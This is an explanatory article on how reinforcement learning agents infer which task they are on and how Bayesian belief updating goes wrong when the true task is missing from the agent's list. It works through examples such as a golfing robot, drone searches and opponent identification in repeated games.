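# When an agent misidentifies which task it has been deployed on

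## How an agent works out which task it is on

Many automated systems start work without being told exactly what their task is. They infer it from early observations, such as a first reward, a few examples or the look of a room. Task misidentification occurs when a system settles on the wrong task, or on a wrong account of the setting, and acts on it, even if everything it does afterwards is competent.

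An everyday example is the crash detector in recent iPhones, which uses the phone's sensors to recognise severe car crashes. According to Apple, when the phone detects a crash, it sounds an alarm and shows an alert for 10 seconds. If nobody responds, it runs a further 30-second countdown, then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its estimated position. Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, the emergency call centre of Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster (University of Cincinnati 2022, in *WCPO*). Jess Kropczynski, a professor of information technology at the university, said the feature was "doing its job". In a sense it was, because it ran the countdown and placed the call, but it had first mistaken a ride for a crash.

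An agent that misidentifies its task misreads its situation, though its goal and skill may both be fine. Two other failures can look much the same from outside. A system can do the right task badly, like a phone that recognises a real crash and then dials a wrong number. Training can also leave a system with a wrong goal, which it pursues however accurately it reads its surroundings.

### Tasks, policies and what the agent cannot see

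A task is what an agent is supposed to do and the conditions it does it in. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a stricter definition, in which a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a rule for rewards, along with how an episode starts, how long it lasts and how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

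A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. When the agent knows which MDP it is in, an optimal policy can depend only on the current state.

Seeing the current state may not be enough when an agent does not know which MDP it is in. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy case with two actions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the bit and 0 if it matches. The right action therefore depends on the bit, which the state does not reveal. If both values of the bit are equally likely, a policy that uses only the state averages a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent with memory can try action 1, learn from the reward whether it was right, and choose correctly on every later step as long as the bit stays the same.

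When an agent can't observe part of the true state, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (MDP). For an agent with an unknown task, Beck and colleagues include the task's identity in the hidden part of the state. The full state then consists of which MDP the agent is in and its current state within that MDP. The agent observes only its current state within the MDP, along with its last action and reward.

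An agent may also fail to identify its task because it has not learned to interpret what it sees, which has the same effect as not seeing it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo has a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure, but the robot has trained on only a few zoos and will misread some new maps. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works every time in the training zoos, so ordinary training favours it, but in a new zoo it may well do worse than peeking.

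To act well, an agent in this position can base its policy either on the whole history of what it has observed or on a summary that keeps everything relevant. One such summary is a belief, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to the tasks it considers possible. The term implies nothing about an inner life. Task inference is the process of getting from observations to that belief. Many systems do not store these probabilities. A neural network trained across many tasks may carry only some internal summary of recent events, in which case the belief is an outsider's approximate description of how the network behaves.

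### Updating a belief

The standard way to revise a belief is Bayes' rule. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, apply it to an agent that owns a policy library, a stored set of policies each learned on an earlier task, and has to pick one for a task nobody has labelled. Write $b(x)$ for the probability the agent gives to task $x$ before an observation $o$, and $P(o \mid x)$ for the chance of seeing $o$ if $x$ were the task (given whatever the agent has just done). The new belief is

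$$b'(x) = \frac{P(o \mid x)\, b(x)}{\sum_{y} P(o \mid y)\, b(y)}$$

The denominator sums over every task on the agent's list so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot chef, which is given invented numbers here. The robot has trained in two kinds of kitchen, A and B, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The low cupboard by the door holds pots in 80% of A kitchens and 20% of B kitchens. If the robot opens the cupboard and finds pots, the numerator of Bayes' rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

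Entropy measures how settled a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{x} b(x)\log_2 b(x)$$

An agent's uncertainty about its task is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when two tasks are equally likely, which is the maximum for two tasks, and 0 when the agent is certain of one. Finding the pots reduced the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.72.

### A belief only ranks the tasks on the list

Suppose the cupboard had held garden tools, which happens in one A kitchen in a thousand and one B kitchen in a hundred thousand. The observation favours A by 100 to 1, so Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The robot is now far more certain than it was after seeing the pots, because of an observation that should hardly ever occur in either kitchen. The likelier explanation is that the robot is in a garage, but a garage is not on its list of possibilities, so it gets no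 probability whatever the robot finds in the cupboard.

The sum in the rule's denominator was 0.5 for the pots but about 0.0005 for the garden tools, so it did reflect how odd the tools were. Dividing by that sum removes this information, since the resulting probabilities must add up to one even if every listed task fits terribly. Entropy cannot recover it, because entropy is calculated only from those probabilities. To catch the problem, an agent needs a separate test of how well the favoured task fits in absolute terms.

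Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use a coin to show that Bayesian methods can become nearly certain of one hypothesis when the alternative is equally wrong. They wanted to explain why these methods so often give near-certainty to particular evolutionary trees, including when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees. In their example the coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. These are equally wrong, and the tosses contain no information for or against either, so the probabilities should ideally stay near 50–50. But after 1,000 tosses, one of the two hypotheses has a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets.

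The odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. A result of 506 heads and 494 tails is ordinary for a fair coin, yet it gives odds of 1.5 to the 12th power, or roughly 130 to 1. The problem is worse with a million tosses, when more than 99% of datasets lead to near-certainty about one hypothesis or the other. It can also occur when the two hypotheses aren't equally wrong. When Yang and Zhu moved the first hypothesis to 42%, slightly nearer the truth, the worse hypothesis still received a probability above 99% in 14.8% of the thousand-toss datasets.

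The coin example is contrived, since few real lists consist of two options that are wrong by exactly the same amount. The garden tools example doesn't need that symmetry, and the underlying problem is common. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of it could have generated the data, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers this the normal condition of applied work. More data gradually reduces the effect of a poor starting belief, but Jewson notes that it generally can't fix misspecification; the belief tends to move towards whichever wrong answer fits the data best.

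### Where a wrong belief comes from

To use Bayes' rule, an agent needs a list of tasks and a probability for each observation under each task, and then it has to carry out the update. Errors can occur in any of these three parts.

The first source of error is that the true task is not among those the agent considers, as in the garage example. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a physical example. A person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot's software represents distance to the table but not distance to people, so it treats the push as a correction about the table and learns to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues argue that keeping track of uncertainty does not protect the robot, because the usual methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

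The second source is misleading evidence, where the true task is on the list but the observations fit a wrong one as well or better. In the roller coaster case, "no crash" was an available answer, but the sensor readings evidently looked more like a crash. An agent that reasoned perfectly from those readings would have reached the same conclusion. A different kind of evidence, such as the phone's location in an amusement park, would have helped.

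The third source is biased updating, where the evidence points to the right task but the agent discounts it or does not use it. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. A correct answer ended the episode, while a wrong one lost the agent a point and gave it another try at the same picture. The correct label stands in for the hidden task, and each penalty is clear evidence because it rules out one label. On new pictures, the trained agent either answered correctly on its first try or repeated the same wrong answer at every later step.

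The agent didn't learn to respond to mistakes because it was trained on pictures it could learn to label perfectly. The best policy for those pictures is to give the right label immediately, which leaves no mistakes to respond to. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a version that moved to its second choice after a penalty, then its third. It performed identically in training and did better on new pictures.

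The source of a mistake is not always easy to identify. If the robot chef starts with a probability of 0.999 for kitchen A and then makes an observation that favours B by four to one, the rule correctly lowers the probability of A only to 0.996. An onlooker would find this hard to distinguish from ignoring the evidence. The roller coaster could also count as a missing task if the designers had considered only crashes and ordinary driving.

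### Looking first or acting at once

Gathering evidence takes time that an agent could spend on the task. A robot chef that opens every cupboard learns the kitchen but delays the meal. Rosman and colleagues study tasks where this matters a lot because time is short, such as sending drones over a wildlife reserve to find poachers who will soon leave. The agent gets only a few trials, and the early ones count. They measure its performance by regret, the difference between the reward it received and the reward the best policy in its library would have received.

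The best compromise between exploration and exploitation is a Bayes-optimal policy, which *VariBAD* (2019) describes as exploring only as far as doing so raises the expected return in the time left. Computing that policy exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest problems, so practical agents use simpler methods. In one popular method, the agent draws a single task at random from its belief, acts for a whole episode as if that task were the true one, and then updates its belief.

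*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) compares this shortcut with an agent that uses its full belief. Both had to find a rewarding target somewhere on a semicircle. The agent with the full belief searched as much of the arc as it could in each episode and skipped the stretches it had already covered. The agent using the shortcut always acted as if it knew the task, even when it was still very uncertain, so it went to one spot per episode until it happened on the target, which took much longer.

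The more confident an agent is about which task it is on, the less it expects to gain by checking, so a confident wrong belief can go uncorrected. Suppose a robot scores one point for each meal that suits the kind of kitchen it is in and nothing for any other meal, and sees no scores until the end. Looking round thoroughly takes as long as cooking one meal and establishes where the robot is. At a belief of 0.8, starting at once earns an average of 0.8 points per meal, so looking first gives a higher expected score only if more than five meals remain. At a belief of 0.99, more than about a hundred must remain. A robot with twenty meals to cook would therefore look round after finding the pots, but start cooking straight away after finding the garden tools.

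## A golfing robot that plays the wrong hole

In a simulation by Rosman and colleagues, a golfing robot becomes certain that the hole is 170 yards away when it is 179. The robot has a list of four distances, and 179 is not among them. The mistake is harmless because the same club suits both distances, but a similar mistake would be harmful if the hole were at 162 yards. The example is simple enough to follow the robot's belief shot by shot.

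### How the robot chooses among stored policies

The robot uses Bayesian Policy Reuse, a method for tasks too short to learn from scratch. It can only pick a policy from its library, run it for a whole episode, look at the result and pick again.

The agent does most of its work in training, when it knows which task it is on. It runs every policy in the library on every kind of task and builds two models from the results. The performance model gives the probability of each level of reward, or utility, for each pairing of policy and task. The observation model gives the probability of each signal for the same pairings. A signal is anything the agent can observe while running a policy that correlates with the policy's performance. It may be the reward itself or something cruder.

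To keep the list short, Rosman and colleagues group tasks into types. Two tasks belong to the same type if each policy in the library scores nearly the same on both, so holes of 170 and 171 yards can share an entry.

On a new task, the agent then works through a loop:

1. It starts with a belief over the known types, giving them equal probabilities if it has nothing better to go on.
2. It chooses a policy, using the belief and the performance model.
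3. It runs that policy for one episode and receives a signal.
4. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, taking the probability of the signal under each type from the observation model, and returns to step 2.

The simplest way to choose is greedily, by taking the policy with the highest expected utility under the current belief:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\tau} \beta(\tau)\, E[U \mid \tau, \pi]$$

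Here $\beta(\tau)$ is the belief in type $\tau$, and $E[U \mid \tau, \pi]$ is the average utility of policy $\pi$ on that type. Running one policy gives the agent information about all the others, because the signal updates its belief about the task and the performance model covers every policy on every known task. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) extends this scheme to deep reinforcement learning.

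The measure of success is again regret. For a new task $x^*$, with $\pi^*$ the best policy in the library and $\pi$ the one the agent chose, the regret for one episode is

$$R = U^{\pi^*}_{x^*} - U^{\pi}_{x^*}$$

The aim is to keep average regret over all episodes low. Since regret compares the agent only with policies in the library, a golfer whose best club misses by 12 yards has no regret as long as it uses that club. Regret therefore does not measure how much performance is lost because a policy is missing from the library. The same limit applies to *Lever* (2026), a system that retrieves stored policies to match a written instruction and then combines them. If the retrieved set lacks the relevant behaviour, no later step can recover it.

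*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) used "policy reuse" in an earlier sense, for a way of speeding up learning. The agent learns a new policy but follows an old one part of the time, so that it explores in more promising places. In a simulated office, an old policy for reaching a goal in the same room gave the agent a large head start, while old policies for very different goals made it learn more slowly than starting from scratch. Even then, the agent was still learning a new policy, whereas Bayesian Policy Reuse can only choose policies from its library.

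### The 179-yard hole

The golfing robot has four clubs, always swings the same way and plays every shot from the same spot. Its sensors are too weak to measure the distance to the hole. After each shot it learns only a rough category, such as "5 to 20 yards too far". It has trained on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, and it gets three shots at a new hole. The table gives, in yards, the distances and spreads that Rosman and colleagues used and the resulting average misses on two of the training holes.

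| Club | Average distance | Standard deviation | Average miss on the 150-yard hole | Average miss on the 170-yard hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wood | 215 | 8.0 | 65 | 45 |
| 3-iron | 180 | 7.2 | 30 | 10.5 |
| 6-iron | 150 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 9-iron | 115 | 4.4 | 35 | 55 |

On the 179-yard hole, the robot starts with equal belief in all four training holes, so the entropy is 1.3863 in natural logarithms, or 2 bits. Rosman and colleagues assume that it opens with the 3-wood. The ball lands 35 yards too far, but the robot observes only that it missed by between 20 and 50 yards. That category fits the 170-yard hole best, and the entropy drops to 0.2237, about what a 94% to 6% split between two holes would give.

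The robot now switches to the 3-iron and lands 13 yards too far, which again fits the 170-yard hole best. From the third shot onwards the entropy is 0.0000, and Rosman and colleagues continued the run to eight shots to show that it stays there. The robot is almost certain that it is playing the 170-yard hole, but the actual distance is 179 yards. The 3-iron averages 180 yards, so it is still the right club, and the remaining misses come from the normal scatter of the shots.

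The method also did well on average. Across 100 holes at random distances between 120 and 220 yards, the robot's second shot typically landed within 10 to 15 yards of the hole, even though few of those holes could have matched a training hole.

Rosman and colleagues describe the belief as a measure of similarity, and the robot correctly ranks 170 as the most similar hole on the list. But the size of the belief doesn't measure how similar the holes are, because it approaches 100% whether the real hole differs from 170 by one yard or nine. The robot also uses the belief as a probability when it chooses a club.

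### A hole where the mistake costs something

The following variant is this report's own and was not part of the experiment. It keeps the clubs and the training holes but puts the hole at 162 yards. For simplicity, the robot measures each miss exactly and every shot flies its club's average distance. The 6-iron is the better club because its shots land 12 yards short, while the 3-iron's land 18 yards too far. But the nearest training hole is at 170 yards, where the 3-iron is better.

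The robot opens with the 3-wood again and lands 53 yards too far. It would expect 45 yards too far on a 170-yard hole and 65 on a 150-yard hole, so the reading is 8 yards from one prediction and 12 from the other. The holes at 110 and 220 are so far from fitting that they drop out. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the shot multiplies the odds of 170 against 150 by

$$\exp\left(\frac{12^2 - 8^2}{2s^2}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{80}{2s^2}\right)$$

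With the 3-wood, whose standard deviation $s$ is 8 yards, an average shot multiplies the odds by 1.87. The gaps of 8 and 12 yards are the same for every club, so only $s$ changes. The factor is 3.04 with the 6-iron and 2.16 with the 3-iron.

| Shot | Club | Result | Odds of 170 against 150 afterwards | Belief in 170 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-wood | 53 too far | 1.87 to 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 6-iron | 12 short | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
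| 3 | 3-iron | 18 too far | 12.3 to 1 | 92% |
| 4 | 3-iron | 18 too far | 26.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 3-iron | 18 too far | 57 to 1 | 98% |
| 6 | 3-iron | 18 too far | 124 to 1 | 99.2% |

After the first shot, the robot thinks the hole is more likely to be at 170 yards than at 150, but it picks the 6-iron because a 3-iron would miss by 30 yards if the hole were at 150. The expected miss is 14.7 yards with the 6-iron and 17.3 with the 3-iron. The 6-iron shot then raises the robot's belief in 170 to 85%, which changes the expected misses to 17.7 yards with the 6-iron and 13.5 with the 3-iron. The robot therefore switches to the 3-iron, even though the 6-iron was the right club. The two clubs have equal expected misses when the belief in 170 is about 73%.

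The switch adds 6 yards of regret to every later shot, which is small compared with the opening 3-wood, which landed 41 yards farther from the hole than a 6-iron would have. But the opening shot happens only once and provides useful information, while the 6 yards recur for as long as the robot plays. Further average shots only make the robot more confident in its mistaken belief about which hole it is playing.

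Opening with a different club does not help much. A strictly greedy robot would start with the 6-iron, which has the smallest average miss over the four training holes. One average shot with it brings the robot's belief in 170 to 75%, just past the break-even point, so the robot abandons the club immediately.

No single shot would look strange to the robot. On a 170-yard hole, it predicts that the 3-iron will send the ball 10 yards too far, and the ball lands 18 yards too far. That 8-yard difference is barely more than one standard deviation. Four such shots in a row are more suspicious, because their average should fall within about 3.6 yards of the prediction roughly two times in three, and it is still off by 8. The robot never compares the average with the prediction, though later extensions of the method do test for an unknown task.

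Holes where the robot settles on the wrong club are fairly rare. With exact readings, its belief settles on the nearest training hole, so it switches from the 150-yard hole to the 170-yard hole at 160 yards. The better club doesn't change until 165 yards, halfway between the average distances of the 6-iron and the 3-iron, so the robot settles on the wrong club for holes between 160 and 165 yards. The same thing happens from 130 to 132.5 yards and from 195 to 197.5. Together, these three bands cover a tenth of the range from which Rosman and colleagues drew their 100 test holes, so an average over those holes would hardly reveal the problem.

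### Why the belief moves to the nearest wrong task

Real shots scatter, so a real run would be less orderly than the table. A 3-iron shot that flew five yards farther than usual would favour 150 over 170 by about three to one. The robot's best guess might alternate between the two holes for some time before settling on 170.

The size of that drift depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a candidate distribution $Q$ fits data that really come from $P$:

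$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is the average amount each observation adds to the log odds of the truth over the candidate. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ and averages $g$ yards apart, it equals $g^2/(2s^2)$. With the 3-iron, the divergence from the truth is 0.62 for the 170-yard hole and 1.39 for the 150-yard hole. Each shot therefore raises the log odds of the 170-yard hole over the 150-yard hole by the difference, 0.77, on average, and $e^{0.77}$ is the factor of 2.16 from before.

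Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed where a belief ends up when none of the candidate hypotheses is true. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list of candidates. The belief converges to the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every candidate starts with a nonzero probability, and no candidate assigns zero probability to an observation that can occur.

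The last condition is easy to break. If a type of miss never occurred in training on some hole, a simple count gives it zero probability there. A single such miss would then rule out that hole permanently, however well the other evidence fit.

Several candidates can also tie for the best fit. Berk showed that the agent's belief then stays within the tied group but may not settle on any one member. Yang and Zhu's fair coin is one such tie, and a hole at exactly 160 yards is another. In both cases the agent can be nearly certain of one candidate and later switch to another.

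The golfer doesn't strictly meet the condition about independent draws either, because it chooses each club based on earlier shots. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended the result to agents that choose their actions. Such an agent's belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest average divergence, where each action is weighted by how often the agent has taken it. The weights make no difference for the golfer, because 170 fits better than 150 whichever club it uses.

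In other problems, the best-fitting task depends on what the agent is doing. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a 1991 example by Nyarko in which an agent's actions can cycle forever, because each action produces data best explained by a hypothesis under which a different action looks better.

If behaviour settles down, it settles on a policy and a belief that support each other. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines this as a pair in which the policy is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the best available fit to the data that the policy produces. When the real distance is 162 yards, the 3-iron and the belief that the hole is 170 yards away form such a pair. The 6-iron and the belief that it is 150 yards away do not, because the results of 6-iron shots fit 170 yards better than 150.

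Adding 162 yards to the list would solve the golfer's problem. But *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that an agent can fail to learn the truth even when it is on the list. In one example, an advertiser sets a budget each period and learns from sales how much advertising helps. Its hypotheses include the true relationship. As its belief settles, so does its budget, and a budget that hardly varies gives almost no information about the effect of changing it. Under fairly mild conditions on how the budget depends on the belief, the advertiser almost never learns the truth. The golfer avoids this problem because a shot with any club helps to distinguish the listed holes.

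Rosman and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of missing tasks. They assume that the known types span the space of possible tasks, so that performance on a new task is approximately an average of performance on the old ones, weighted by the belief. This seems sensible for the 162-yard hole, since 60% of 170 plus 40% of 150 is 162, and a belief of 60% in 170 would even lead the robot to keep the 6-iron. But the belief won't stay at 60%, because repeated updates by Bayes' rule will move nearly all of it to one hole.

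Bervoets and colleagues study a more cautious rule, under which an agent moves only part of the way from its old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives, and takes smaller steps as evidence accumulates. The agent's predictions converge to those of the closest mixture of candidates. For the 162-yard hole and the 6-iron, that mixture would put about 70% on 170, just below the point at which the robot changes clubs. The margin is narrow and the hole was chosen to cause trouble, so this example is not enough to recommend the rule in general. But it does show that discounting evidence, which is an error when the right task is on the agent's list, can improve the agent's choices when that task is missing.

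### Better signals, selection rules and larger libraries

The golfer received one rough signal per shot. To test how much the signal matters, Rosman and colleagues simulated a bank's telephone service with 20 language models, each suited to one kind of caller. The service picks a model for the whole call. If it fails to understand the request, the caller becomes frustrated, then annoyed, then angry, and may hang up at any stage. A successful call scores 10 and any other call scores −3.

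Rosman and colleagues compared three signals over 1,000 calls. Regret was lowest when the service observed the full sequence of the caller's states, higher when it observed only the reward at each step, and highest when it observed only the final score. This makes sense because the service cannot tell from a final score of −3 how badly the model suited the caller. With each signal, regret eventually fell to zero.

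The three signals carried different amounts of information by design, so their ranking is no surprise. The experiment also showed that a poor signal delayed the right answer without preventing it. This result depended on every caller matching one of the 20 models. The golfer on the 162-yard hole had exact readings and still settled on the wrong club, because that hole was not listed and a better signal only helps it identify the nearest listed hole sooner. Richer signals also need larger observation models, and a real bank may have no reliable way to measure a caller's frustration.

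Rosman and colleagues then tested ways of choosing a policy in a simulated wildlife reserve, a grid of 26 by 26 cells with 68 places where poachers might be. Each place is a separate task with its own drone policy in the library. A flight returns a noisy signal that is stronger when the poachers are nearer, and flights over four hilltops cover a wider area. The table shows how six selection rules performed over 50 flights, averaged over ten random tasks. The last column gives the standard deviation of regret across those tasks after the 50th flight.

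| Selection rule | How it picks a policy | Convergence | Spread of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with random trials | Highest expected utility, but a random policy 30% of the time | Not within 50 flights | 86.2 |
| Probability of improvement | Most likely to reach a set target above the current best estimate | Not within 50 flights | 101.7 |
| Sampling the belief | Best policy for a task drawn at random from the belief | About 15 flights | 10.9 |
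| Belief entropy | High expected utility and low expected uncertainty afterwards | About 15 flights | 13.8 |
| Knowledge gradient | High expected utility now and a better choice next time | About 15 flights | 18.5 |
| Expected improvement | Best prospects over all possible improvements on the current estimate | Fastest | 11.1 |

Trying every policy in turn would take 68 flights, so 15 is far fewer. The two failures happened for opposite reasons. Rosman and colleagues attribute the poor result of probability of improvement to too little exploration, a weakness that earlier work had also found. The greedy rule with random trials kept exploring at the same rate, so it went on choosing bad policies even after it had the information to avoid them. All 68 places were on the list, so an agent can fail to find the right task in the time allowed even when its list is complete. Ten tasks are too few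 to rank the four successful rules with much confidence.

Expected improvement also converged faster than a standard method that evaluates each policy separately. That method learns only about the policy it just tried, while a single flight under Bayesian Policy Reuse updates the belief about all 68 places.

In a last test, Rosman and colleagues gave the agent policies for only a random subset of the 68 places but drew the poachers' location from all of them, so the library lacked policies for some tasks. Regret fell as the library grew and as the agent got more flights. The results average over familiar and missing tasks, so they don't show how much extra flights help when the library has no policy for the right place. Rosman and colleagues assume that training lasts long enough to cover the necessary types and that the environment is benign. The second assumption fits this application poorly,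 because poachers have good reason to go where the drones have no policy for finding them.

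## Game-playing agents that meet an unfamiliar opponent

Evasive poachers are one example of a wider problem, in which the agent's task includes another decision-maker. In a game, the result of a move depends on the opponent's reply, so a new opponent strategy is a new task even if the rules stay the same. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about teammates. An agent that reuses stored policies can therefore treat each known opponent as a separate task and store the best response to it.

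Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, extended Bayesian Policy Reuse in this way and called the result BPR+. They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The opponents used three well-known strategies:

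- Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. The best response is always to cooperate, which earns 3 points a round.
- Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects. The best response is to play Pavlov too, which also earns 3.
- Bully always defects. The best response is always to defect, which earns 1.

### When the nearest stored opponent is a poor match

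Suppose the agent's library covers Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, but the opponent is Bully. The stored response to Tit-for-Tat, always cooperating, earns nothing. The stored response to Pavlov ends up alternating between cooperating and defecting, which earns 0.5 points a round. Constant defection would earn 1, but it isn't in the library, so the agent earns less than it could whichever opponent it thinks it is facing.

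The loss can be much larger. In one test in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, a simulated agent had policies for reaching four goals near the corners of a square, and then faced goals near the middle of the sides. An agent that could only reuse those policies finished with a score of −895, while one that could learn a new policy finished with −40. Each step subtracts roughly the distance to the goal from the score, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. An agent that stays at the nearest goal it has a policy for is seven to nine units from the real one, which accounts for most of the difference.

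### When the opponent switches after the belief has settled

An agent can also misidentify an opponent it already knows. Suppose it knows opponents A and B, starts from even odds, and sees evidence each round that favours the actual opponent by four to one. After 20 rounds against A, the odds in favour of A are 4 to the 20th power, or about a trillion to one. If the opponent then switches to B, an agent using Bayes' rule needs another 20 rounds to bring the odds back to even. If the switch came after 500 rounds against A, it would need another 500.

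The usual fix is to set a minimum for each probability, as BPR+ does. With a minimum of 0.01, the odds in favour of A can't exceed 99 to 1, however long the agent has played against A. After the switch, the belief in B rises to 4%, 14%, 39% and then 72%, overtaking the belief in A in the fourth round. In the actual experiment, BPR+ detected a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully within three rounds.

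A longer list needs a lower floor. With 68 possible opponents and a floor of 0.01 on each, the favourite's probability could never exceed 33%. A floor of one in a million avoids that, but the agent in the example would then need about 10 rounds to notice a switch. Another option is to model the chance of a switch directly, by moving a little probability between opponents before each update. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses a filter of this kind as a comparison method. Like the floor, this method only helps with switches between opponents already on the list.

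Agents can also revise their estimates of an opponent too quickly. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that estimates how patient its opponent is, on a scale where 1 means that waiting costs nothing. A single offer moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. The developers then made the agent take only part of each Bayesian step at first, and fuller steps as evidence accumulated. Against an opponent whose true value was not among the values the agent considered, this cut the average error after three observations from 0.053 to 0.023. As in the example of the 162-yard hole, discounting evidence helped because the right answer was missing from the agent's options.

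### Three alarms for an unknown opponent

To notice an opponent that is not on the list, BPR+ uses the probabilities that Bayes' rule would otherwise divide away. For each known opponent $\tau$, it averages the probability of the last $n$ rewards, given the policy $\pi_j$ it was using when it received reward $r_j$:

$$\hat{p}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(r_j \mid \tau, \pi_j)$$

If this average is below a threshold for every opponent on the list, the agent concludes that it faces a new one. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) kept this test in Deep BPR+, a version for games with image inputs. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler test in its method, Bayes-ToMoP.

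| Method | What it tracks | Window | Alarm | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+ | Average probability of its rewards under each known opponent | Last 7 rounds | Below 0.8 for every known opponent | Explores, models the opponent, computes a best response and stores it |
| Deep BPR+ | The same average, using the total reward from each episode | Last *n* episodes | Below a preset threshold for every known opponent | Trains a new response, starting from a network distilled from the old ones |
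| Bayes-ToMoP | Its own win rate | Last *h* episodes | Below 0.7 | Learns a new response from scratch and stores it |

The 0.8 threshold works for BPR+ because rewards in this game are almost entirely predictable once the agent knows its opponent. If a known opponent made two rewards equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.5, and the alarm would go off even when the agent had identified that opponent correctly. The Bayes-ToMoP test detects bad results rather than surprising ones, so it misses a new opponent that the agent beats 75% of the time, even if a better response would win every game.

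Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested the BPR+ alarm with a library that lacked the Bully strategy. The opponent played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again, for 100 rounds each. When Bully first appeared, the agent's belief and rewards oscillated until the alarm went off, and the agent had learned the right response by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, the agent took about three rounds to select that response. In a longer test, BPR+ started with an empty library and played 2,000 rounds against an opponent that switched at random every 200. It averaged 2.17 points a round. An agent told about every switch would have averaged 2.32, and an older method that explores at random until it finds a match averaged 2.11.

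Zheng and colleagues were concerned that rewards can also reveal too little about the other player's policy. For example, in a cooperative game where two players score only if their policies match, an agent that scores zero can tell that it guessed wrong but not which of the remaining policies its partner is using, so it may have to try them one by one. Deep BPR+ therefore also uses the other player's moves to estimate that player's policy. It multiplies the ordinary Bayesian probability of each stored policy by a weight that is larger the more closely the moves match that policy.

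The comparison used two cooperative grid games and a small soccer game, in which the other player switched among six, five and five policies respectively. Deep BPR+ identified the policy more accurately than BPR+ in all three games. Its advantage grew when the switches came faster, because BPR+ was often still searching when the next switch came. In a second test, the agent had no responses to two of the policies, and it learned them faster when it started from the distilled network. This test was easier than it might have been, because the other player kept to one policy until the agent had finished learning.

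Identifying an opponent more accurately does not guarantee better play. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studied pursuers with a fixed library of responses to different kinds of evader. One selector identified the evader and used the matching response, while another learned which response produced the most reward. The second did better, even though it often chose a response meant for a different evader. One reason is that a response can be too risky when several evaders are still plausible. Bayesian Policy Reuse accounts for this by averaging over its belief about which evader it faces. The other reason is that switching policies mid-chase can lead to positions that the matching response was not trained on.

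### Opponents that also reason about the agent

The methods described so far assume that an opponent follows a fixed strategy until it switches to another. An opponent that itself uses Bayesian Policy Reuse breaks this assumption, because it keeps changing its policy in response to the agent. Bayes-ToMoP therefore keeps a second belief, about what the opponent expects the agent to do, and uses it to predict the opponent's next policy. How heavily it relies on that prediction depends on its recent win rate.

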